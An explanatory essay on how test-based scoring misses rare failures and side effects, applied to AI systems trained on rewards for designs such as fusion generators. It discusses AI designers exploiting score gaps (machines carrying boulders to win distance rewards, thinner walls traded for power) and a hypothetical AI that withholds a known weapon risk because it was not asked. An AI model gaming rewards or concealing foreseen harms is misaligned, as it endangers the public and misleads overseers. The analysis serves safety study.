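# Hidden failures and unmeasured side effects in engineering designs judged by test results

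## What a passed test shows, and why AI training raises the question

Engineers judge most designs by testing a prototype or computer model under chosen conditions, and they accept a design if its measurements are good enough. A design that passes can still fail once in ten thousand runs, wear out years early, harm people in a way the test didn't measure, or break in weather the test didn't include. Reliability engineers have studied such failures for decades. These failures now also matter to AI developers, who train systems to write software and design objects by rewarding them for test results. A gap in a test then affects the AI system being trained as well as the design being tested.

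Suppose a developer asks an AI system to design a fusion power generator, a machine that would make electricity by fusing light atomic nuclei. The developer builds each design and scores it by the power it delivers. A high score shows that the generator works on the test, but not that the people living near it will be content with what it does, since it can deliver its full power while leaking radiation or slowly cracking its own walls. Nobody can run this experiment yet. According to Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post on the Commonwealth Fusion Systems blog, only one machine has so far achieved net fusion energy. The generator is still a convenient example because one number can measure how well it serves its main purpose.

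### The exchange between William_S and Ramana Kumar

The example comes from comments posted in August 2022 under John Wentworth's *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022). The post appeared on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Wentworth argued that supervisors who watch an AI system for harmful intentions will miss any harm the system never thinks about. He compared this to the Hawaii chaff flower, which died out because people built things nearby without thinking about keeping it alive.

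A commenter called Buck suggested asking the system directly whether people would be happy with the outcomes of the action it had just proposed. Wentworth doubted that organisations would ask. Even if they did, nobody knows how to train a system to turn such a question into a query to its own model of the world. People also do not know which questions to ask, so the answers can all omit an effect they would hate but never notice.

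William_S asked why developers who cannot get a sound answer to "will we be happy with this?" should expect a generator that does anything reliably in the world, and not just a document that looks to them like a plan for one. Ramana Kumar answered that people can easily build a feedback mechanism for whether something works reliably, but cannot easily build one for whether they will be happy with the outcome. The mechanism might be a panel of human raters, or a sensor reading from a simulation or a test run. Getting high scores from it takes capability, and on Kumar's account a system becomes able to get things done by being optimised for those scores. William_S agreed that scoring generators by their power is easier than scoring them by whether people will be happy with the outcome, and proposed rewarding critiques of a plan as a way to approach the harder task.

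Kumar's answer explains why training can produce competence without acceptability. People can measure a generator's output with a power meter, but they have no comparable way to measure whether the design is acceptable. That leaves open whether the part they cannot measure will turn out badly. The word "reliably" also covers more than a power meter can measure. A test run shows that one generator delivered power for as long as the run lasted. It is much harder to get feedback on whether the thousandth copy will deliver power, or whether the first copy still will in its twentieth year, so a good deal of what engineers call reliability belongs with the qualities Kumar considers hard to measure.

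Another commenter, leogao, sorted the possible harms by what the AI system knows. The system may intend the harm, foresee it as a side effect and not care, or fail to foresee it. The distinction matters for judging designs because a method of getting honest answers from the system would reveal the side effects it foresaw, but people would still have to look for the ones it didn't.

### The garage generator

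Wentworth had used a fusion generator two years earlier to make a related point. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, from August 2020, a user asks GPT-N, an imagined successor to the GPT language models, for a cheap and simple fusion generator to build in a garage. The machine works as advertised, the user shares the plans online, and clean power spreads. The user never asks whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb. GPT-N would have answered yes, but it had no reason to mention this without being asked. Soon anyone can build a thermonuclear warhead at home, and nobody can take the plans back.

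Wentworth concluded that a system is unsafe if its safety depends on the user asking the right questions. Some tablesaws stop automatically when skin touches the blade, because their designers dealt with the hazard once. With an ordinary saw, every user has to avoid the hazard every time, and sooner or later someone loses a finger. One commenter thought Wentworth's conclusion was too strong, since accident rates have probably fallen for centuries as people learned from accidents.

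A different objection, from one commenter, is that the scenario shows misuse rather than misalignment (an AI system pursuing something other than what its makers or users intend). In this view, GPT-N gave the user what the user wanted, and the damage came from making a very dangerous technology available to everyone. The commenter's remedies were accordingly to keep the model's weights private and tightly control what released models can do.

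The objection is right about who does the harm, and restricting access to the model would keep some bomb-builders away from it. But a reply elsewhere in the thread points out that a small, trusted group could ask for a generator to help the world without realizing it could be turned into a bomb. Whether the problem is called "misuse" or "misalignment" makes little difference to someone who has to approve the generator, because the design could already be turned into a bomb when it passed its power test, and the test could not detect that. Another commenter doubted the scenario because a bomb-builder needs materials as well as plans, and charging the capacitors to start a fusion reaction would draw enough electricity to attract investigators.

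The scenario lacks one part of Kumar's argument, which is training on test results. GPT-N continues human text, and nobody trained it on the power output of generators. The story therefore illustrates a harm that no test covered, but it gives no reason to think that such training makes these harms more common.

### Terms

From here on, a *test* is any set-up that produces a measured result for a design, whether a physical rig, a simulation or a software test suite. The *test score* is the number or pass/fail result people use to compare and select designs. *Outcome feedback* means judging or training a designer only by the measured results of its designs. *Process feedback* means judging or training it by the steps and reasons that led to a design.

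A *latent failure mode* is a way a design can fail that is present from the start but does not show up in the tests the design has passed. An example is a weld that will crack in its ninth year. An *unmeasured side effect*, such as the garage bomb, is a consequence of building or using a design that no test records, whether or not the design does its job.

A stellarator is a fusion device that holds hot gas, or plasma, in a twisted magnetic field. In *Agentic Stage-One Stellarator Optimization* (Zhang, Meng and Xu, 2026), an AI agent running on the model GPT-5.6 Sol worked to improve the shapes of such plasmas. The agent chose the settings for each round of optimisation, and a conventional physics code did the calculation. A score ranked the candidates, but a shape was accepted only if it met seven separate requirements. One was that the sharpest curvature of its surface stay below 33.2 per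 metre. This is a *limit*, a measured requirement that a design must meet but gains nothing by exceeding. Five of the 23 starting shapes met all seven requirements, and 19 did after optimisation.

*Margin* is the distance between what a design can bear and what it is expected to bear. In one longer run, the agent started from a shape with a curvature of 50.997, far over the limit of 33.2, and finished with one at 33.111, about 0.3 per cent inside it. Over the 23 shorter runs, the median was 33.00. Such shapes have a comfortable margin if someone set the limit well below the curvature at which trouble starts, but almost none if trouble starts at the limit itself.

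The same study also shows how much a long list of requirements can leave out. It leaves for later tests whether anyone can build coils to produce the field, what loads those coils would carry, and how turbulence would affect the plasma. Omitted requirements like these can be added to the optimisation. *A proof-of-concept for automated AI-driven stellarator coil optimization with in-the-loop finite-element calculations* (2026) did this for coil loads by calculating the mechanical stress in the coils and minimising it directly.

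### How a score changes a model

Reinforcement learning changes the designer, whereas choosing the best of several designs does not. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the common version, in which a program marks the model's work. The model receives a problem and generates a batch of candidate solutions. The program gives each solution a 1 if it judges the solution correct and a 0 if not. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in small steps that make the solutions marked 1 more likely and the others less likely. Over many problems, the model drifts towards whatever passes the checks. The mark is the only information about a solution's merits that the training procedure uses. Two generator designs with the same mark therefore have equal influence on the parameters, even if one of them would poison people nearby. The resulting tendencies carry over into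 later designs that nobody tests.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, applied the method to machines, using the physics of the building game *Besiege*. They first showed a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, nearly ten thousand examples of valid machines, and then trained it on the reward

R = (1 if the machine is valid, otherwise 0) × P,

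where P measures performance. For vehicles, P was the distance travelled in the right direction. For catapults it depended on how far and how high the boulder flew, and the researchers had to add constraints against machines that rolled or carried the boulder, since distance alone would have rewarded those too. Training substantially improved the best machine the model found in a fixed number of attempts. It also made the model's output less varied, and the model mostly refined mechanisms it already had. The researchers list what the benchmark omits: material properties, manufacturing processes, tolerances, safety margins and cost.

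The same kind of training may well spread from games to serious engineering, such as power station design. *Engineering as Code* (2026) describes the same sequence in software, mathematics and chip design. Someone finds a way to write down what counts as correct, a computer can then check work against that definition in under a second, and the quick check makes reward training effective. Engineering design has lagged because it lacks such checks. As engineers write these checks, whatever the checks leave out will matter more.

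### Four gaps in any test

The power test of the fusion generator can miss a problem in four ways.

- Hazards never probed: nobody built a test for the harm, as with the bomb in the garage.
- Rare failures: the generator explodes once in many thousands of starts, and the engineers started it two hundred times.
- Slow damage: radiation weakens the walls over fifteen years, and the test lasted a month.
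- Changed conditions: buyers use less pure materials, or run the machine harder, than the engineers did.

More testing of the same kind helps reveal rare failures and, if it goes on long enough, slow damage. It cannot reveal a hazard that no instrument records, and it reveals little about how the design behaves in conditions that the rig does not reproduce.

### Left to chance, or made worse

All four gaps exist no matter who designed the generator. There are two competing hypotheses about what outcome feedback adds to them, and these have to be judged on the evidence.

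The first is *neglect*, in which selection by test score leaves an unmeasured quality to chance. If a generator's power has nothing to do with how easily someone could turn it into a bomb, the most powerful of a thousand designs will be, on average, as easy to convert as the other 999. The second is *trade-off*, in which selection makes the unmeasured quality worse. If thinner walls pass more heat to the turbines but crack sooner, the most powerful of a thousand designs will tend to have thin walls, and the most powerful of a million will tend to have thinner ones. Selection can also improve some unmeasured qualities. A generator that shakes itself apart in the first minute delivers little power, so selecting for power eliminates such designs.

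Selecting harder and then measuring a quality that was not in the score can distinguish neglect from trade-off. The quality stays roughly the same under neglect but declines as the score rises under trade-off. The *Besiege* experiment cannot distinguish the two because its simulation has no material strength or cost to measure. The stellarator run comes closer. Partway through, Zhang and colleagues had a shape with a curvature of 30.49, comfortably inside the limit. The shape they finally chose had a more symmetrical magnetic field, but its curvature was 33.111. They remark that "improvement in one metric can consume margin in another". Curvature could rise only as far as its limit, but no limit protects an unmeasured quality that trades off against the score in the same way.

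Neglect can do as much damage as trade-off. The chaff flower in Hawaii died even though the builders gained nothing from its death. A complicated machine is unlikely to be safe by chance, because most possible arrangements of its parts are dangerous or useless. An experienced engineer who thickens a wall out of habit is adding protection that isn't needed to score well. The two hypotheses differ most in what a remedy requires. Under neglect, a developer can produce many high-scoring generators, inspect them for the missing quality, and keep a good one with little loss of power. Under trade-off, the safe generators are the weaker ones, so the developer has to give up power to get them.

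## Finding the hazards a test was never built to show

To find a hazard that no instrument records, someone has to work through the design on paper, ask what could go wrong, and decide which of the possible failures need their own measurements. Engineers do this with set procedures called hazard analyses. Each gives the analyst a starting point and a fixed series of questions, so the result depends less on what the analyst happens to think of.

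### Starting from parts, from intentions and from losses

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a design. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) divides it into four steps. The analyst sets the scope, lists the ways each part can fail, and records the causes and effects of each failure. Finally, the analyst rates how severe the worst effect would be, how often the failure is likely to occur, and how likely someone is to detect it. The three ratings combine into a risk priority number, which helps engineers decide what to fix first. For a fusion generator, one entry might describe a coolant pump that seizes, stopping the coolant flow and causing the wall to overheat.

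Each row of a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) table begins with a broken part, so the method tends to miss accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. Analysts also usually consider one failure at a time, so they can overlook two small faults that are dangerous only together.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, looks for ways each section of a plant could deviate from what it should be doing. A team goes through the drawings section by section, combining quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". If "reverse flow" is possible in a coolant pipe, for example, the team records what could cause it, what would follow, and what already protects against it. Because HAZOP looks for deviations, it tends to miss harm from a plant that is running exactly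 as its designers intended.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses people want to avoid. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed it for systems with a lot of software, where accidents often begin with a bad command and not with a broken component. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, set out the chain:

1. List the losses, such as deaths or contaminated land, and the hazards, meaning the states of the system that could lead to them.
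2. Draw the control structure: who or what gives commands to what, including human operators.
3. For every command, look for four kinds of unsafe control action: failing to give the command when it is needed, giving it when it does harm, giving it too early or too late, and stopping it too soon or continuing it too long.
4. Write a safety constraint that rules out each unsafe action. A full analysis also works out how the action could come about, for instance through a faulty sensor or a misinformed operator.

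If the generator's software can seal off its fuel pipes, STPA makes the analyst consider what happens when it seals them ten seconds late, even if every valve works perfectly. But the analysis is limited to what is included in its first two steps. If nobody lists the theft of nuclear material as a loss, or nobody draws the maintenance contractor in the control structure, the later steps won't prompt the analyst to consider them.

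### A coverage table for the fusion generator

Most designs for fusion power plants burn deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and hold the plasma with superconducting magnets. Suppose the developer scores generators by net power and run time, and rejects any whose walls get too hot. A first table of what the test covers might look like this.

| Quality | Place in the test | What could bring it to light | What would measure it |
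|---|---|---|---|
| Net power | Scored | It is the purpose | Power meter |
| Run time | Scored | It is the purpose | Clock |
| Peak wall temperature | Limit | FMEA of the cooling system | Sensors in the wall |
| Tritium release (tritium is radioactive and leaks easily) | Nobody records it | HAZOP: "more pressure" in the fuel pipes | Air and water monitors, and an account of all fuel going in and out |
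| Activated waste (neutrons make the structure radioactive) | Nobody records it | A list of every material and where it ends up | Calculation from the alloys and neutron dose, checked on samples |
| Magnet failure (a coil stops superconducting and its stored energy turns to heat) | Nobody records it | FMEA of the coils | Deliberately triggering the failure in a spare coil |
| Diversion to harmful use | Nobody records it | STPA, if someone lists weapons use as a loss | Specialists trying to convert the design |

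No single procedure fills all the rows. Activated waste is the easiest to miss because it builds up even when nothing breaks, deviates or receives a wrong command. Selecting for power can also increase this waste, not just leave it unchecked, because deuterium-tritium fusion produces neutrons in proportion to its power. With the same materials, more power therefore means more radioactive walls. A different alloy could weaken that link, but measuring power gives the developer no reason to look for one.

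The last column matters as much as the third. Once the developer has put a tritium monitor on the rig, they can set a limit on tritium release, as with wall temperature. Diversion is harder to limit because no instrument measures it. The developer has to pay people to attempt it and then judge how close they came to succeeding.

### How much the procedures find

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled comparison of STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis with 21 students. Fault tree analysis starts from one accident and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. Three groups of seven analysed the software of a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-warning system. Each group used each method once, each time on a different system, and had two hours per task.

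| Method | Share of all reported safety requirements | Share of requirement types | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.63 | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 0.231 | 0.40 | 88 minutes |

The first column, which the researchers call "recall", is each method's count divided by the total that all three methods reported, so the figures add up to one. It doesn't show what share of the real hazards each method found. A hazard that every group missed doesn't lower any score, and a longer list scores higher even if the extra entries don't matter. The methods differed significantly in how many requirements they produced, and STPA took significantly longer than the other two, but the difference in time between FMEA and fault tree analysis could be due to chance. All the figures come from nine group reports by people with little experience of safety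 analysis. It is fair to conclude that STPA led beginners to write down more requirements, of more kinds, but took them longer.

Other evidence also supports STPA but has weaknesses. Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with the standard aerospace safety process on an aircraft wheel brake. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's summary, STPA identified hazards that the standard process omitted, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations, but Leveson invented STPA, so the comparison was not independent. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot study at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. Had they done the analysis at the start, it would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This evidence is more relevant to someone considering STPA because the incidents were real,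 but it doesn't show how many other incidents the analysis would have missed.

*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes a conclusive way to check a hazard analysis, which is to keep the original list of causes and compare it with the hazards people report over the system's whole life. Few developers can wait that long, but accident investigators sometimes make the comparison for a single failure.

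### The Boeing 787 battery

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), cleaners noticed smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston on 7 January 2013. A lithium-ion battery in an equipment bay was on fire. One of its eight cells had short-circuited internally and gone into thermal runaway, an uncontrollable rise in temperature and pressure, which then spread to the other seven. Nine days later, another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after a battery of the same model failed.

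Boeing had predicted that cells would vent, or release their contents, about once in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours when the second event happened, which makes the observed rate at least 380 times the prediction. Two events are a small sample, but if the prediction had been right, the chance of two so early would have been roughly one in 70,000. The Japan Transport Safety Board later counted three events in under 250,000 flight hours, still more than a hundred times the predicted rate.

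Boeing's engineers listed internal short circuits as a cause of venting in their safety assessment, which included an FMEA. But they wrongly assumed that the damaged cell would vent smoke without destroying its neighbours. The only documented test behind this assumption took place in 2006, when the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail into one cell. The neighbouring cells warmed up but did not vent. However, the battery was a pre-production version without the electrical grounding it would have on the aircraft, and GS Yuasa ran the test at the bay's usual temperature rather than at the battery's permitted maximum of 70°C.

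After the fires, US investigators repeated the nail test at 70°C and the runaway spread to every cell. Japanese investigators ran three tests. The runaway spread in both tests with a grounded battery connected to its charger, even though one was at only 30°C. It did not spread in the third test, with an ungrounded battery at 30°C. The investigators also found that the cells began heating themselves at 62°C, below the temperature at which Boeing allowed the battery to operate.

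The predicted rate had a similar weakness. GS Yuasa derived it from about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design, none of which had failed, but the NTSB found no documented comparison between how those cells were used and the stresses of flight. The battery passed its formal qualification tests, which covered external short circuits, overcharging and complete discharge, but none of those tests forced a cell into runaway.

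Reviewers at Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, could have caught the error. But the assessment did not state the assumption that runaway would stay within one cell, so nothing in it prompted them to question that assumption. There had also been a warning in November 2006, when a development battery burned at a supplier's building. Investigators suspected an internal short circuit followed by overcharging of another cell. The battery was then redesigned with added protection against abnormal charging.

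Each entry in the effects column of a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a prediction of what a failure will do. Engineers have to either test that prediction under the worst conditions the design will meet or make the design safe even if the prediction is wrong. Boeing eventually took the second approach with the 787 battery, putting it in a steel enclosure with a duct to the outside of the aircraft, which protects the aircraft even if every cell burns.

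### Chlorofluorocarbons

Unlike the 787's engineers, who misjudged a hazard they had listed, the chemists who introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) missed one they had never listed. Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could poison people or catch fire when they leaked. Thomas Midgley and colleagues, working for General Motors, looked for a refrigerant that was neither toxic nor flammable. In 1930 Midgley demonstrated one in public by inhaling it and exhaling it onto a candle, which went out.

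CFCs passed the tests that mattered to people with a refrigerator at home. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gas, once released, survives for decades, drifts up to the stratosphere, and breaks apart in ultraviolet light. This frees chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields living things from that light. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to restrict CFCs two years later.

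The property that got CFCs through the tests also made them harmful. A gas that barely reacts with anything will not burn or poison people, and for the same reason it lasts long enough to reach the stratosphere. Nobody in 1930 gained anything by damaging the ozone layer, but choosing gases that were safe in the kitchen favoured ones that persist in the air. A persistent gas also needs chlorine or bromine to do this kind of damage, so the trade-off was not complete. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced many CFCs, contain neither and spare the ozone layer. However, they turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down as well.

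### Whether people can ask about what they have not thought of

In Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, the user never asks whether the generator could become a bomb. Wentworth attributes this mistake to not knowing which questions about the world matter, rather than to doubt about what the user values. If that is right, asking people more carefully what they want will not help.

One reply is that the AI is hardly essential to the story. An inventor could spend years designing the same generator in a garage and overlook the same danger. On this view, society could reduce the risk through compulsory courses that teach inventors how to look for unexpected consequences, red teams (people whose job is to attack a design), and structured interviews. These measures won't catch everything, but neither will an AI, since it is not omniscient. Wentworth agrees that the story doesn't depend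 on the AI, but argues that a system able to design machines far beyond human understanding needs a matching ability to notice subtle problems with them.

The reply is convincing about the garage bomb, because "Could someone turn this into a weapon?" is a standard question for anyone who works with nuclear technology, and an inventor who had taken the course would ask it. Hazard analyses work the same way, replacing the hopeless question "What have we not thought of?" with hundreds of small ones that people can answer.

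The two historical cases are less encouraging. The 787 engineers had already identified the battery hazard, so more brainstorming would not have helped. They needed a red team to challenge their answer to it. No course could have taught Midgley how chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone, because nobody knew. But a standard question about where the gas goes after it leaks might have shown that it accumulates, which would have been a reason to release less of it until someone understood the consequences.

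Wentworth's point matters more as designs become harder to understand. Every procedure described here needs someone who can say what happens when a pump stops or a command arrives late. If an AI system designs a generator on principles its reviewers don't understand, they can still go through the guide words, but they can't say what would happen in each case.

### Language models as hazard analysts

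Reviewers in that position might ask another AI system to fill in the answers, and researchers have begun to test how well language models do this. *From Documents to Database* (2025) reports the clearest figures. It compared a model's lists of the places where 12 types of industrial equipment can fail with failure mode and effects analyses (FMEAs) written by experts. When given the full text of the relevant guide document, the model found 84 per cent of the experts' entries, and 99 per cent of what it listed matched an entry of theirs.

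Those figures depend heavily on the document. Supplying reference material improved precision, the share of correct entries, by up to 20 times. The model was largely collecting what someone had already written down, which saves labour but does little to find hazards that no document mentions. Identifying where equipment can fail is also easier than predicting what happens after it fails, which is where the 787 assessment went wrong.

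False entries were more of a problem in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025). The model had to decide which hazards could lead to which losses, using 75 pairs from five worked examples in the STPA Handbook. For a radiation therapy system, it found every link the experts had marked but also proposed too many others. On rechecking the handbook's examples, the researchers found several valid links that the experts had left out. Expert lists can therefore be incomplete, and some of a model's "false" hazards may be real. But the researchers were judging their own tool, and people with no stake in it might have accepted fewer of the extra links.

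The choice of score can hide hazards that a model predicts wrongly. In *RECALL-MM* (2025), a model predicts which of ten hazard categories apply to a product from its picture, and researchers compare the prediction with US product recall records. The score is the share of products for which the model's answer includes the recorded hazard, so a model that named all ten categories every time would get a perfect score. The researchers chose this score because a product can have several hazards while the record gives only one, but a high score would not show that the model can tell a dangerous product from a safe one.

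Tetteh and colleagues try to prevent missed hazards by using ordinary software to list the cases the model must consider. For every command in the control structure, their program creates a slot for each of the four kinds of unsafe action, so 20 commands produce 80 slots. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. Across models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, though these are counts of output rather than confirmed hazards. The model also drafts the losses and control structure used to generate the slots, so any controller it omits gets none. The researchers also list familiar faults in such tools, including citing safety standards that do not exist and writing constraints too vague to test.

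Most studies of models working alone reach cautious conclusions. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and a related method unaided, and found weaknesses in both models' analyses. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) calls for better reasoning and specialised training before HAZOP can rely on them. Newer models probably miss less. For now, it makes sense to use a model to suggest additional failure modes that supplement an expert analysis, as Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) set out to do for radiotherapy planning software in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*.

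Agreement with experts cannot show whether a model would catch hazards they miss. A better test would give the model a design as it stood before an accident, check whether its list of hazards includes what later went wrong, and count how many other entries a reviewer would have had to read. The accident would have to be more recent than the model's training data, since data from the public internet probably covers the 787.

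## Working out how rare a failure a clean test record can rule out

Suppose a hazard analysis of the fusion generator lists an explosion at start-up as a risk, and the engineers start the machine 200 times without one. Explosions are clearly not common, but the engineers need to know how common they could still be before they decide whether to sell the generator.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the chance that the generator explodes on any one start. The chance that it survives n starts in a row is (1 − p)^n. The engineers can rule out any value of p that would have given a clean record less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

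(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this value of p the 95 per cent upper confidence limit. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 200 clean starts, the limit is about 1.5 per cent, so the generator could still explode as often as once in every 67 starts. For a machine that runs continuously and fails at a constant rate, the limit after a clean running time T is about 3/T.

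The same calculation shows how little GS Yuasa could learn from its 14,000 industrial battery cells, none of which had failed. Even if their owners had used them exactly as a 787 would, the true failure rate over their time in service could have been one cell in about 4,700, or one eight-cell battery in about 580.

The bound assumes that the runs are independent, that each carries the same risk, that they resemble real use, and that the engineers notice every failure. Two hundred starts on one cool morning provide much less evidence than 200 independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, work out what testers can conclude when a failure on one run changes the chance of failure on the next. The bound also doesn't account for failures that become more likely with age, because it assumes a constant failure rate.

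### A billion hours and a hundred million miles

Aviation rules require each critical system on an airliner to fail catastrophically less than once per billion hours. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, even if a system just met this requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. To demonstrate that rate by testing, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take about 342,000 years on one machine or 342 years on 1,000 machines.

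Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways to shorten testing, including fixing each bug as it appeared and predicting the repaired program's reliability from the trend. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent as programmers removed the first few bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The last bugs take so long to find because those that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

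Testing faster than real time helps most when a system rarely receives inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, it would need 1.3 years of testing, compared with over a million years for a flight controller. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second in normal use, so faster testing saves little time. The generator's emergency shutdown, which might act a few times a year, is a much better candidate, if a simulation can reproduce the emergencies.

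The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To measure the death rate to within 20 per cent, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Testing before release can therefore show whether a car often hurts people, but not whether it kills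 them more often than human drivers do.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on such extreme reliability. Under the guidance for British nuclear plants at the time, engineers were never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, and were to add separate protection if they needed greater reliability. Testers can check a claim of that size by running 30,000 demands without a failure.

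### What engineers may add from prior knowledge

The bound uses only the test record, but engineers usually know more. In a Bayesian calculation, they start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and revise it using the record.

Littlewood and Strigini first gave every failure rate equal weight, to represent ignorance. After a clean time T, the chance of a further time t without failure is then

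T / (T + t).

With this prior, a machine that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and about a one in 1,000 chance of running for another million. The probability that its failure rate is below 3/T, where T is the time it has run without failure, is 95 per cent, so the Bayesian and classical answers agree.

They admit that this prior is unrealistic, so they also consider an engineer with real knowledge of the system. The engineer runs a 1,000-hour test and wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In their example, the engineer must already have put that chance at 46 per cent before the test, so the test itself supplies little of the confidence.

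An estimate of the chance of failure could come from the success of earlier products. If a design method has succeeded n times out of n, and the engineer began with no opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product has a one in 12 chance of failing. The same estimate would apply to an AI system that had designed ten good generators, but the chance of failure would be higher if its eleventh design relied on a new principle.

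Later researchers worried about how much Bayesian analysis requires engineers to assume. With few or no failures in the record, the conclusion depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that convenient assumptions about it can lead to dangerously unsound reasoning. In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only a belief they can defend, such as "we are 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is below this value". They then use the most pessimistic prior consistent with that belief.

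Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that a driverless car causes deaths at no more than a tenth of the rate for human drivers. For a clean record, the most pessimistic prior consistent with that belief puts 90 per cent of the probability exactly at a tenth of the human rate and the other 10 per cent just above the human rate. About 76 million clean miles would then make the engineers 95 per cent sure that the car is no worse than human drivers, compared with 275 million on the classical calculation. If they were only 50 per cent sure at the start, they would need 300 million.

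*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing to a feasible amount. But somebody has to justify the 90 per cent confidence with evidence other than miles driven. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to records that contain failures. Software updates complicate the method because a new version has no record of its own. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that carry evidence over from the old version if engineers have grounds to think the update was an improvement.

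### Why rare failures barely affect a reward

All these calculations concern a single design chosen before testing. A search over many designs lets more flawed ones through. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 generators, of which ten are sound and 990 have a 1 per cent chance of exploding at each start, and the developer starts each one 100 times. A flawed generator has a 37 per cent chance of surviving all 100 starts, so about 362 flawed designs pass along with the ten sound ones. A developer who picks one of the passing designs at random has a 97 per cent chance of picking a flawed one.

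The developer can correct for this. To be 95 per cent sure that no design above the limit has slipped through, the developer replaces 3/n with about 10/n for 1,000 candidates, or 17/n for a million. Alternatively, the developer can pick a winner and start it another n times. The limit of 3/n applies to those new starts because they played no part in the choice. (Selection inflates numerical scores as well as pass rates.)

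The problem is harder in reinforcement learning, because a failure can change the model only if it happens during training. The table gives the chance of seeing a failure at least once.

| True failure rate | In 100 runs | In 3,000 runs | In 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 26% | almost 100% |
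| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.3% | 10% |

If the model's designs share a flaw that causes an explosion once in 10,000 starts, and training includes 3,000 starts, there is about a three in four chance that no explosion occurs and the flaw has no effect on training.

Even when an explosion does occur in testing, it barely lowers the design's average reward. Suppose a successful start scores 1 and an explosion scores 0. A design with the flaw explodes once in 10,000 starts, so its average is only 0.01 per cent below that of a sound design. If the flaw is a thinner wall that also yields 0.1 per cent more power, and the reward rises with power, the flawed design has the higher average, and even unlimited testing would only make the preference for it clearer.

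The developer could subtract 10,000 points for an explosion. That corrects the average, but three times in four the penalty is still never applied. When it is applied, it counts against every feature of the design, including those that had nothing to do with the explosion.

### Making failures more common in the test

Every way round the bound adds some knowledge beyond the number of clean runs, and the answer is only as good as that knowledge.

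In importance sampling, engineers deliberately test more often in the conditions where they expect trouble, and then correct for having done so. If they run the generator on impure fuel 50 times as often as buyers will, each failure on impure fuel counts as one fiftieth of a failure. For k test runs, the estimated failure probability is

(1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over the runs,

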